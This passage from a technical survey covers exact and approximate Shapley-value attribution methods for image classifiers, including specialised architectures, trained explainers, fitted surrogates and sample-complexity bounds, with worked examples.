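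Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds the second-order term. This gives the correct values for a product of two activations, but for a product of three it gives each activation 0 instead of 1/3. Its heat maps average the gradients over all positions, so for an earlier layer they aren't exactly the Shapley values of the approximation either. In the experiments, Cai also explains a combination of the logit and the log-probability, which isn't linear, so even the values for the last layer are approximate. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 on a combined measure of explanation quality, a very small gain over Grad-CAM's 78.64.

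Class activation maps therefore give Shapley values for the logit in a game whose players are positions in the last feature map, which is a different game from the one whose players are pixels. A position's activation can depend on evidence from anywhere in the photograph. If the network detects the head and a wing together and records the result at the head's position, that position gets all the credit, even though the wing also contributes to the output. Enlarging the map and laying it over the photograph hides this. Many versions also set negative values to zero, so the values no longer add up to the output.

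### Networks designed for exact values

Another option is to build a new network whose interactions are easy to list. In *Shapley Explanation Networks*, Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) build one from modules with only two to four inputs. Each module computes the Shapley values of its own function by trying all the coalitions, at most 16. The shallow version of the network adds up the modules' outputs, so by linearity, adding up their Shapley values gives the exact values for the whole network. But this version can't represent an interaction among more inputs than a single module has.

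The deep version feeds the Shapley values from one stage into the next. The final scores are no longer Shapley values, although they still add up to the output and a feature that equals its baseline still gets zero. For example, let three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 when present and 0 when absent. The first stage computes $ab$ and gives $a$ and $b$ half each. The second multiplies $a$'s half by $c$ and splits the result between $a$ and $c$. The output is $abc/2$, so the true Shapley values are 1/6 each, but the network's scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1/4, 0 and 1/4. Input $b$ gets no credit, although removing it would reduce the output to zero.

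Wang and colleagues report that the deep version reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 82.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than a comparable convolutional network but far below the best CIFAR-10 models. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the deep version's scores differed from the exact values by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.0001 for the shallow version.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, avoid the limit on the number of inputs. Each unit $u$ in their network depends on a set $R_u$ of inputs and outputs zero if any of them is absent. It therefore represents a single interaction. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs $z_u$, so the Shapley values are

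$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|},$$

and one pass through the network provides everything in this formula. The bird classifier would need only three units, for the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, with weights 1, 1 and −1. In general, a network can have at most as many interactions as it has units. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough in practice, because in the ordinary networks they examined, most interactions were close to zero.

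HarsanyiNet reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. To check the values, the researchers chose 12 players at random, kept the rest present, and evaluated every coalition of the 12. The errors were around $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error. On images, the players are again positions in a feature map, because an ordinary convolutional layer processes the pixels first. Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 93.9% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10 for the deep Shapley explanation network, lower than its inventors reported, so their comparison probably overstates HarsanyiNet's lead. Both designs require training a new classifier, so neither can explain an existing one.

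### Which models are tractable

Decision trees and linear models also have fast exact algorithms, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) adds Gaussian processes and some kernel models to the list. A tensor train shows how an exact method can cover all $2^n$ coalitions without evaluating them one by one. It is a model that assigns a small matrix $A_k(x_k)$ to each feature and multiplies the matrices in order to get its output. With a fixed baseline $b$, the outputs for all coalitions of size $s$ add up to the coefficient of $t^s$ in

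$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(A_k(b_k) + t\,A_k(x_k)\bigr).$$

Expanding this product gives one term per coalition, with a factor of $t$ for each feature present. A program can multiply the brackets from left to right, keeping only one running total per power of $t$. To find the Shapley value of feature $i$, it replaces that feature's bracket with $A_i(x_i) - A_i(b_i)$, multiplies each resulting coefficient by its Shapley weight, and adds the results. The number of operations grows polynomially in $n$ instead of exponentially.

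*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves a more general result for the marginal value function and shows that parallel processors can make the calculation even faster. If the matrices can be connected in any pattern instead of a chain, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

The results also apply to binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer, but limiting the width helps because a narrow network can be converted into a tensor train. The conversion time contains a factor of $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of matching inputs a neuron needs to switch on. For a width of 100 and $R = 10$, this factor is $10^{100}$, so the result is of little use for image classifiers,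 which usually have wide layers.

Exact Shapley values are harder still to compute for ordinary networks. The problem is intractable in general even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. The neuron's logit is a weighted sum, which is easy to divide among the inputs, so all the difficulty comes from converting the logit into a probability.

Whether exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently also depends on the value function. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three common choices: baseline, marginal and conditional. For a decision tree and a distribution given by a dataset, baseline and marginal Shapley values take polynomial time to compute, while conditional ones are NP-hard. For neural networks, even the baseline version is hard. Tree ensembles are tractable if they average their trees' outputs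 but not if the trees vote, because a majority vote is another nonlinear output layer.

### Hard in general, easy for some images

A hardness result concerns the worst case, and a particular network and image may be much easier. The algorithm in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tries to handle large groups of coalitions at once. It starts with all coalitions in one group and computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output for the whole group. If the bounds are too far apart, it picks a feature and splits the group into coalitions with and without that feature. It repeats this until the bounds on the Shapley values are tight enough or meet.

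To compute the Shapley value of one of the bird's wings, it could first split on the head. Without the head, the wing adds nothing, so this one step accounts for half the total weight. With the head, the wing adds 1 if the other wing is absent (weight 1/6) and 0 if it is present (weight 1/3), so its Shapley value is 1/6.

Boetius and colleagues used this to explain a convolutional network's score for the digit 4 on an MNIST image of a 2, with an 8 by 8 grid of squares as the players and zero as the baseline. There are more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, but the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds because the score was constant across many of them. This is fast for a general-purpose method, but it is a result for one image with only 64 players, and other inputs may not have such large groups of coalitions with the same score.

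The tabular tests were less favourable. They used the marginal value function with 100 background data points and a ten-minute time limit. The largest search space for which the algorithm computed exact values had about $2^{25}$ coalitions. For a dataset with 60 features, it could only bound each value to within 10% of the model's output, and it failed to do even that on three datasets with fewer features.

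If a model's structure doesn't make exact Shapley values feasible, they can be computed for a second model that approximates it. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, fit a tensor network with the same shape as the input graph to a predictor's outputs on masked inputs, then compute Shapley values from the fitted network. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) does the same for tabular models. The values are exact for the tensor network, but they can differ from the original model's values wherever the two models differ.

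## Trained explainers and fitted surrogates

Besides a tensor network, the second model can be a decision tree or a short list of interactions, whose Shapley values a program can also compute exactly. Researchers fit the second model to the original model's outputs on a few thousand coalitions of one input, so they have to fit a new one for every image. A trained explainer is instead a neural network that takes any image and outputs all its Shapley values at once. A developer trains it in advance on many images.

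### Learning Shapley values without examples

The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute Shapley values for many images and teach the network to reproduce them, but computing enough of them would take far too long. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use KernelSHAP's regression as the training loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i(x, y; \theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

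Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ a class, and $S$ a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. Each training step adds up the explainer's scores for the players in $S$, compares the sum with the actual change in the model's output, and adjusts the explainer to shrink the difference. FastSHAP solves this regression for all images together, rather than separately for each image as KernelSHAP does, so a coalition evaluated on one photograph of a dog can improve the scores for another.

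The loss is lowest when the explainer outputs exact Shapley values, provided that the scores always add up to the right total, the explainer is flexible enough and there is enough data. To get the total right, FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the players. The image experiments left this step out, which shifts all of an ideal explainer's scores by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. For the bird classifier, the loss without the step is lowest at (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.8 instead of 1. Adding a third of the missing 0.2 to each score gives the Shapley values, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The same correction works for every game because KernelSHAP's weights treat all players alike.

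The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the players were the 196 squares of a 14 by 14 grid. A supervised surrogate provided the value function, so the targets were conditional Shapley values. The table gives areas under deletion and insertion curves for accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 deletion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 insertion (higher is better) | Imagenette deletion | Imagenette insertion |
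|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same value function | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

These tests depend only on the ranking of the squares. KernelSHAP also ran with its software's default settings, which probably gave it far too few samples for 196 players. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could compare the scores with accurate Shapley values. For three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls to match the accuracy of a single pass through the explainer, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

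Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes for Imagenette and 694 for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. After that, each explanation took about 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 35 seconds for KernelSHAP on Imagenette. In the time it takes to train FastSHAP, KernelSHAP could explain about 250 Imagenette images or 1,500 CIFAR-10 images. In their survey of estimators, Chen and colleagues call this speed after training the method's major advantage, since developers handle the training and users get fast explanations.

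### Hiding patches from a transformer

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adapts FastSHAP to vision transformers, which can ignore missing patches. A vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The paper's method, ViT Shapley, removes a patch by setting its attention scores to a large negative number in every layer, which makes its weight zero. The visible patches then receive no information from the hidden ones, and the method needs no replacement pixels.

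When a transformer had been trained only on complete images, its predictions held up well with fewer than a quarter of the patches missing, but deteriorated as more were removed. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's predictions from randomly masked images. At its optimum, this copy computes the conditional value function, as the supervised surrogate does.

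The explainer starts from the fine-tuned copy and outputs one score per patch and class. Training it on Imagenette took 19 hours on two graphics cards and about 30 million model calls (9,469 images, 32 coalitions per image and 100 passes through the data). For MURA, a collection of X-rays of bones and joints, training took 60 hours. Once trained, the explainer produces an explanation in about 10 milliseconds.

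| Method | Imagenette deletion | MURA deletion | Milliseconds per Imagenette image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 10 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.779 | 0.551 | 1,551 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 8,213 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 810 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | – |

Covert and colleagues also computed reference values for 100 Imagenette images by running KernelSHAP until its estimates converged, which took 300,000 to 1.2 million model calls per image. The explainer's scores had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the reference values for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in the reference values unexplained. The reference values had a better deletion score than the explainer's, at 0.589, so a more accurate explainer would probably do better on this test.

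Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model calls per image to match the explainer's accuracy, and the version that also evaluates the complement of each sampled subset needed about 40,000. Training the explainer took 30 million calls, which is as many as the faster version of KernelSHAP would use on about 750 images.

### What the training loss guarantees

Covert and colleagues prove that a low training loss implies a low attribution error, provided the scores add up to the right total. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values and $H_{n-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$, then

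$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

For the mean squared error, the relation is an exact equality:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 = 2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*).$$

This is because KernelSHAP's weights penalise errors of the same size equally if they leave the total unchanged. In the bird example, the exact Shapley values have a loss of 1/9, and the remove-one scores (1, 0, 0) have a loss of 1/6. Multiplying the difference, 1/18, by $2H_2 = 3$ gives 1/6, which is the squared distance between the two sets of scores, as expected.

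For 196 patches, the factor $2H_{n-1}$ is about 11.7. This factor converts the difference in loss between two explainers into a difference in mean squared error. But $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown for a real classifier, so the loss doesn't show how far the better explainer is from the exact Shapley values. Nor is $\mathcal{L}^*$ zero, because even exact Shapley values can't predict the output of every coalition when the players interact.

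The guarantee also holds only on average, over images like those in the training data. An explainer trained on X-rays from one hospital could give wrong scores for images from another hospital's scanner, and the output would look normal. Forcing the scores to add up to the right total makes such errors harder to notice, since the total is correct even if the individual scores are not. Covert and colleagues tested their explainers on new images from the same datasets, which doesn't measure how well they work on images from other sources.

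Trained explainers can also miss rare behaviour within the training data. Suppose a classifier responds strongly to a sticker that appears in one photograph out of 10,000. An explainer that always misses the sticker has almost the same average loss as one that finds it, yet the sticker may be what an auditor is looking for. Running the classifier on a few dozen coalitions of the image and comparing its outputs with the sums of the scores provides a partial check. This can reveal a gross failure, but interactions between features also cause mismatches.

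*FW-Shapley* trains an explainer for weighted Shapley values, which give some coalition sizes more weight than others and don't generally add up to the model's output. On CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers and clothing, the explainer's insertion score averaged 27% higher than FastSHAP's, and it was just as fast, at 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images. Because its target is different from FastSHAP's, the higher score doesn't mean that it estimates ordinary Shapley values more accurately.

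The derivation of its loss is also approximate, because it assumes that neighbouring coalition sizes have almost equal weights. If those weights were exactly equal for all sizes, the method would reduce to ordinary Shapley values. But at the setting that most favours large coalitions, the weight for two players is 16 times the weight for one.

### Assuming few interactions with few players

A fitted surrogate avoids the problem of unfamiliar images because it learns only from the image being explained. But a few thousand outputs can't determine a game with $2^{196}$ coalitions unless the game is simple. Two common assumptions are sparsity, which means that only a few interactions are large and the rest are close to zero, and low degree, which means that the large interactions involve only a few players each. Unlike a proof from the network's architecture, neither assumption identifies the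 zero interactions in advance, so the method has to search for the large ones. There are about 2.3 billion possible interactions among five patches alone.

The bird example shows how a surrogate that leaves out a larger interaction can give the wrong Shapley values. The interactions are 1 for the head with either wing and −1 for all three patches. A surrogate limited to pairs drops the −1, so its Shapley values are (1, 1/2, 1/2) instead of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). They add up to 2, although the classifier's output is 1. The surrogate is correct on seven of the eight coalitions and wrong only on the full image, which is the input the user wants explained.

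Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe the game with Fourier coefficients $F(T)$ instead of Möbius coefficients:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

The term for a set $T$ changes sign each time a member of $T$ joins the coalition. If $T$ has an even number of members, the term is the same for the empty and the full coalition, so there is nothing to share. If the number is odd, symmetry divides the change equally among the members:

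$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For the bird, the Fourier coefficient for the set of all three patches is 1/8. Dropping it changes the Shapley values to (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), which sum to 5/4. The error is smaller than with Möbius coefficients because it is spread over all eight coalitions, each off by 1/8. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form for a related reason, since Möbius coefficients amplify noise.

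Sparsity also depends on the choice between the Möbius and Fourier forms. A pattern that requires ten patches at once takes one Möbius coefficient to represent but 1,024 small Fourier coefficients, so a method that looks for a few large Fourier coefficients could easily miss it.

### Finding interactions with an error-correcting code

SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients without trying every set:

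1. Choose eight random groups of players. Each of the $2^8 = 256$ ways to select some of the groups defines a coalition, which contains the players that are in an odd number of the selected groups. Run the model on all 256.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which mixes the coefficients of many sets. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
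3. To find out which set it belongs to, repeat the first two steps with a chosen group of players switched from present to absent or the reverse. The coefficient of $T$ changes sign if the group contains an odd number of $T$'s members. Several such switches give a pattern of signs that identifies $T$.
4. Subtract the identified coefficients from the other sums, which may leave new sums with only one large coefficient, and continue.

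The groups in step 3 come from an error-correcting code, so the pattern can be read even when many small coefficients disturb the sums. SPEX also repeats the procedure with three independent choices of random groups, so coefficients mixed together in one may be separate in another.

Kang and colleagues set up the code for interactions among at most about five players, which requires roughly $3 \cdot 256 \cdot 5 \cdot \log_2 n$ model calls for $n$ players, or about 38,000 for 1,000 players. They used SPEX on texts with around 1,000 features and found that it predicted language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions. They used images only in a case study, where a model answers questions about a picture and the players are patches of that picture.

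### Trees fitted to one image

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by fitting gradient-boosted trees, a sum of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees predict the model's output from the list of players present. One of the four test tasks involved explaining CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as players. On this task, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's model calls to predict the outputs equally well. The budgets ranged from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ calls, or about 900 to 3,600 for 72 players.

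A decision tree grows by choosing the split that helps most at each step, so it easily finds an interaction if some of the inputs involved already have an effect alone or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues checked whether this is typical on the captioning task and on film reviews. They took the sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and found that over 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. This follows partly from the Fourier form, because a pattern that needs several patches at once has coefficients of equal size for all subsets of those patches. Trees would struggle with a patch that raises the output as often as it lowers it, depending on another patch.

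ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough for the captioning task and the film reviews. The usual accuracy measure tests the surrogate on coalitions drawn uniformly from all $2^n$, so a surrogate can score well and still give inaccurate Shapley values. With 72 players, nearly all coalitions drawn this way contain between 24 and 48 players, but the Shapley formula puts about two-thirds of its weight on other sizes.

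Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, skip the Fourier step. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes Shapley values and interactions directly from the trees. Each leaf of a tree has a value $c$ and applies to the coalitions that contain $r$ required players and none of $l$ excluded ones. A required player switches the leaf on if it arrives after the other required players and before all the excluded ones. An excluded player switches the leaf off if it is the first excluded player to arrive and all the required players are already there. Their Shapley values are therefore

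$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\;l!}{(r+l)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{r!\;(l-1)!}{(r+l)!}.$$

A tree for the bird could first check for patch 1, then for patch 2, and for patch 3 only if patch 2 is absent. Two of its leaves have the value 1:

| Leaf | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 present, 2 absent | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

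These values are exact for the tree, with no truncation. Computing them was usually faster than extracting Fourier coefficients, in some cases more than 10,000 times faster.

### Correcting the surrogate's errors

A surrogate $\hat v$ rarely matches the model perfectly, and its Shapley values are then biased. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, remove this bias using linearity, which gives $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(\hat v) + \phi_i(v - \hat v)$. The first term is exact, and sampling provides an estimate of the second:

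$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(\hat v) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\bigl[v(S) - \hat v(S)\bigr]\,\frac{w_i(S)}{D(S)}.$$

The sum runs over $m$ sampled coalitions, and $D(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$. The weight $w_i(S)$ is $1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{|S|-1}\bigr)$ if $i$ is in $S$ and $-1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\bigr)$ if not.

For the bird surrogate without the three-way interaction, the residual $v(S) - \hat v(S)$ is −1 for the full picture and 0 for every other coalition. If all eight coalitions are equally likely to be drawn, the full picture is drawn one time in eight on average and gives each patch a correction of −8/3. The other draws give no correction. The average correction is therefore −1/3 per patch, which changes the attributions from (1, 1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The correction replaces structural bias with sampling error, which is lower when the surrogate is more accurate because the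 residuals are smaller.

The estimate is unbiased only if the surrogate was fitted to different coalitions from those used for the correction. Trees fit their training coalitions closely, so the residuals on those coalitions are too small and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues split the coalitions into parts, fit a surrogate to all parts but one, use the remaining part for the correction, and average the results over each choice of held-out part. Using the same coalitions for both steps introduces some bias, but the result is still exact once the sample includes every coalition. Witter and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX guarantees neither an unbiased estimate nor an exact result when every coalition is sampled.

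Tests of the method covered eight datasets and used 10 to 640 model calls per player. With trees as the surrogate, its error was up to 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP. However, KernelSHAP was more accurate than the tree version when few calls were used.

ProxySHAP uses the same correction but reuses the coalitions, because splitting them made its estimates worse. Thies and colleagues tested it mainly on interactions, using 54 datasets. The image classifiers had 14 to 25 players, few enough to calculate exact values for comparison. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude, although a version of KernelSHAP for interactions did better on some games with around 30 players and many calls. The games with more than 1,000 players all used tabular data and boosted-tree models, which may favour a tree surrogate.

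The correction reliably improved Shapley values on tabular data, but it could worsen estimates of interactions when there were many players. In a test on CLIP with 60 to 72 players, it took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations. That test used Banzhaf interactions, which weight all coalitions equally, so it is weak evidence about whether the correction would help Shapley values for images.

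If an image has 196 patches and the surrogate is off by 0.1 on every coalition, correcting the surrogate with 1,000 coalitions leaves a standard error of about 0.01 per patch, according to the variance bound that Thies and colleagues prove. A probability divided among 196 patches averages at most about 0.005 per patch, so estimating a typical patch's share well would take many thousands of model calls.

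One could apply the same correction to a trained explainer, whose scores define an additive surrogate for each image. This would remove the explainer's bias even on unfamiliar images, but it would require the model calls that the explainer was meant to avoid.

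## How many model calls guarantee a given accuracy

Correcting a trained explainer takes extra model calls, and the standard errors so far describe only the typical size of an error. A sample-efficiency guarantee is stricter. It gives a number of calls after which the error is almost certainly below a chosen limit. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, call an estimate $\hat\phi$ an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximation if

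$$P\bigl(\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the error, and papers use different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest error of any player, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors. If each of 196 patches is off by 0.001, the $\ell_\infty$ error is 0.001 and the $\ell_2$ error is 0.014, so the same $\varepsilon$ is much stricter in the $\ell_2$ norm. A guarantee also requires an assumption about the game, usually that the model's output stays within known limits.

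### A bound for permutation sampling

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent random numbers can stray from its expected value. For $m$ numbers between $a$ and $b$,

$$P\bigl(|\text{average} - \text{expected value}| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\Bigr).$$

Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, used it to build confidence intervals for the voting power of individual players, and it works the same way for features. If the model's output is a probability, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so $b - a = 2$. After $m$ passes of permutation sampling, the chance that a particular player's estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ players, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most $n$ times as large. Setting $2n\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}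 = \delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

Each pass takes about $n$ model calls. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the 196 patches of a photograph need about 179,000 passes, or $3.5 \times 10^7$ calls. Its 50,176 pixels need 290,000 passes, or $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ calls. A graphics card that classifies 1,000 images a second would take ten hours for the patches and 24 weeks for the pixels.

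These numbers are higher than usually needed because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for even the worst possible game. Bachrach and colleagues tested their intervals on voting games and found that sampling was typically much more accurate than the bound guaranteed.

With few players, a program can evaluate every coalition. Five players have 32 coalitions, while the bound requires 636,000 calls. At this tolerance, full enumeration takes fewer calls than the bound for up to 21 players.

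This comparison assumes that one call gives the exact value of a coalition, as it does with a fixed baseline. With the marginal value function, $v(S)$ is an average over data points. Enumeration with five players would then have to estimate each coalition's value to within 0.005, since a marginal contribution is the difference between two such values. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 140,000 samples per coalition and over four million calls in total. Permutation sampling avoids these extra calls by drawing a new data point for every pass. The resulting marginal contributions still lie between −1 and 1 and have the right average, so 636,000 calls are still enough.

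Some methods sample orderings and also estimate each coalition's value. *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (2026) estimates the values with simulations, and its proof adds the error from the simulations to the error from using a finite number of orderings. Noise in the coalition values can make the ranking of players unreliable. In an experiment in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), the players were 20 training images and $v(S)$ was the accuracy of a network trained on the images in $S$, which varies with the random seed. The Shapley rankings from five runs were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.038.

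### Tolerances larger than the attributions

Estimates can meet an accuracy guarantee and still be useless if the tolerance is large compared with the pixel values. If 50,176 pixel values add up to 1, their average is about 0.00002, and a tolerance of 0.01 is about 500 times that. A program that scored every pixel zero without running the model would meet the guarantee for any image in which no pixel's value is more than 0.01 from zero.

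Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for data valuation, where the players are training examples. If the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that no single example affects the trained model much, then giving all examples the same value is a good approximation. This takes no sampling and never fails, but it can't show which examples matter.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the pixels are ranked correctly either. *Data Banzhaf* notes that an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee preserves the order of two players only if their true values differ by at least $2\varepsilon$. If no pixel has a negative value, at most 50 of the 50,176 pixels can be worth 0.02 or more. The guarantee allows any order among the rest.

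A more useful tolerance would be some fraction $c$ of the average share, so $\varepsilon = c/n$. Substituting this into the formula and multiplying by $n$ calls per pass gives

$$\frac{2n^3}{c^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

model calls, which grows with the cube of the number of players. For errors of at most a tenth of the average share, the patches need $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ calls and the pixels $3.7 \times 10^{17}$. The card from before would take five months for the patches and almost 12 million years for the pixels.

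Knowing more about the game can reduce the number of passes needed. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gives a number of passes that grows with the square of the range of a player's marginal contributions, if that range is known. If no pixel could change the output by more than ten times the average share, 290,000 passes would again be enough for the stricter tolerance. But we can't assume this for an ordinary image classifier, because changing a few pixels sometimes changes its answer.

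Fewer calls would also be needed if adding a pixel never lowered the output. Marginal contributions would then lie between 0 and 1, so their variance could not exceed their mean. A pixel with an average share would need about $n/c^2$ passes for a standard error of $c/n$, and the total number of calls would grow with the square of $n$ instead of the cube. That is still $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ calls for the pixels, but only four million for the patches. This is a best case, because real classifiers sometimes become less confident when more of the image is visible.

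One might want the error for each pixel to be small relative to that pixel's Shapley value. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, explain that this is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to achieve it for every game.

### Using each call for every player

Permutation sampling uses each model call to update the estimates for only one or two players, even though the output for a coalition is evidence about every player, present or absent.

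Jia and colleagues borrow an idea from group testing, in which a laboratory pools many samples and tests them together. They run the model on random coalitions and, for each pair of players, estimate the difference between their values from the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. They then look for a set of values that fits all the differences and adds up to the right total. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, reaching a given $\ell_2$ error takes on the order of $n(\log n)^2$ model calls, compared with $n^2 \log n$ for permutation sampling. The method draws coalition sizes with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP, although the derivation is different.

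Even fewer model calls are needed if the output never falls when a player joins and only a few players have large Shapley values. The paper's summary gives the number of calls as order $n \log\log n$, but a later passage gives it as $n \log n \log\log n$. The evidence that only a few players have large values comes from using 1,000 MNIST training images as players, so it doesn't show that the same is true of pixels.

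### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter keep KernelSHAP's regression but change how often each coalition is drawn. In statistics, the leverage score of a data point measures how much that point can affect a fitted regression, and sampling points in proportion to their scores is a well-understood way to solve a large regression approximately. Computing the scores normally requires going through all the data, which here means all $2^n$ coalitions. Musco and Witter prove that after a small reformulation the score of a coalition $S$ is simply $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. This leads to an easy sampling rule:

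1. Draw a size between 1 and $n - 1$, with all sizes equally likely.
2. Draw a random coalition of that size and add its complement.
3. Run the model on both, and solve KernelSHAP's regression with weights that correct for the sampling.

KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions much more often than Leverage SHAP does. With 196 patches, 17% of KernelSHAP's coalitions have exactly one patch visible or exactly one hidden, compared with 1% for Leverage SHAP.

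The guarantee concerns the regression's weighted squared error. With probability $1 - \delta$, the estimates fit the game almost as well as the exact Shapley values do, with an error at most $1 + \rho$ times theirs. This takes on the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\rho\,\delta}$$

model calls, and it holds for every game. Musco and Witter then convert it into a statement about the attributions:

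$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|_2^2.$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the part of the game that the best additive fit leaves unexplained, divided by the part it explains beyond an equal split. If the game is additive, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimates are exact. For the bird classifier, the unexplained part is 1/9 and the explained part is 1/18, so $\gamma = 2$. In the experiments, all the regression-based methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ increased.

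"Near-linear" therefore refers to a fixed $\rho$, which isn't an error in the attributions. For the attributions, Musco and Witter's proof implies that

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|_2^2 \le \rho \cdot 2H_{n-1}\,L^*,$$

where $L^*$, the loss of the exact Shapley values, and the sum $H_{n-1}$ are the same as in the error formula for trained explainers. A typical error of $c/n$ per player corresponds to an $\ell_2$ error of $c/\sqrt n$, so $\rho$ has to be about $c^2/(2nH_{n-1}L^*)$. The number of calls is then on the order of $n^2 H_{n-1} L^*/(c^2\delta)$. This is near-quadratic in the number of players, unless the game becomes closer to additive as the players become smaller.

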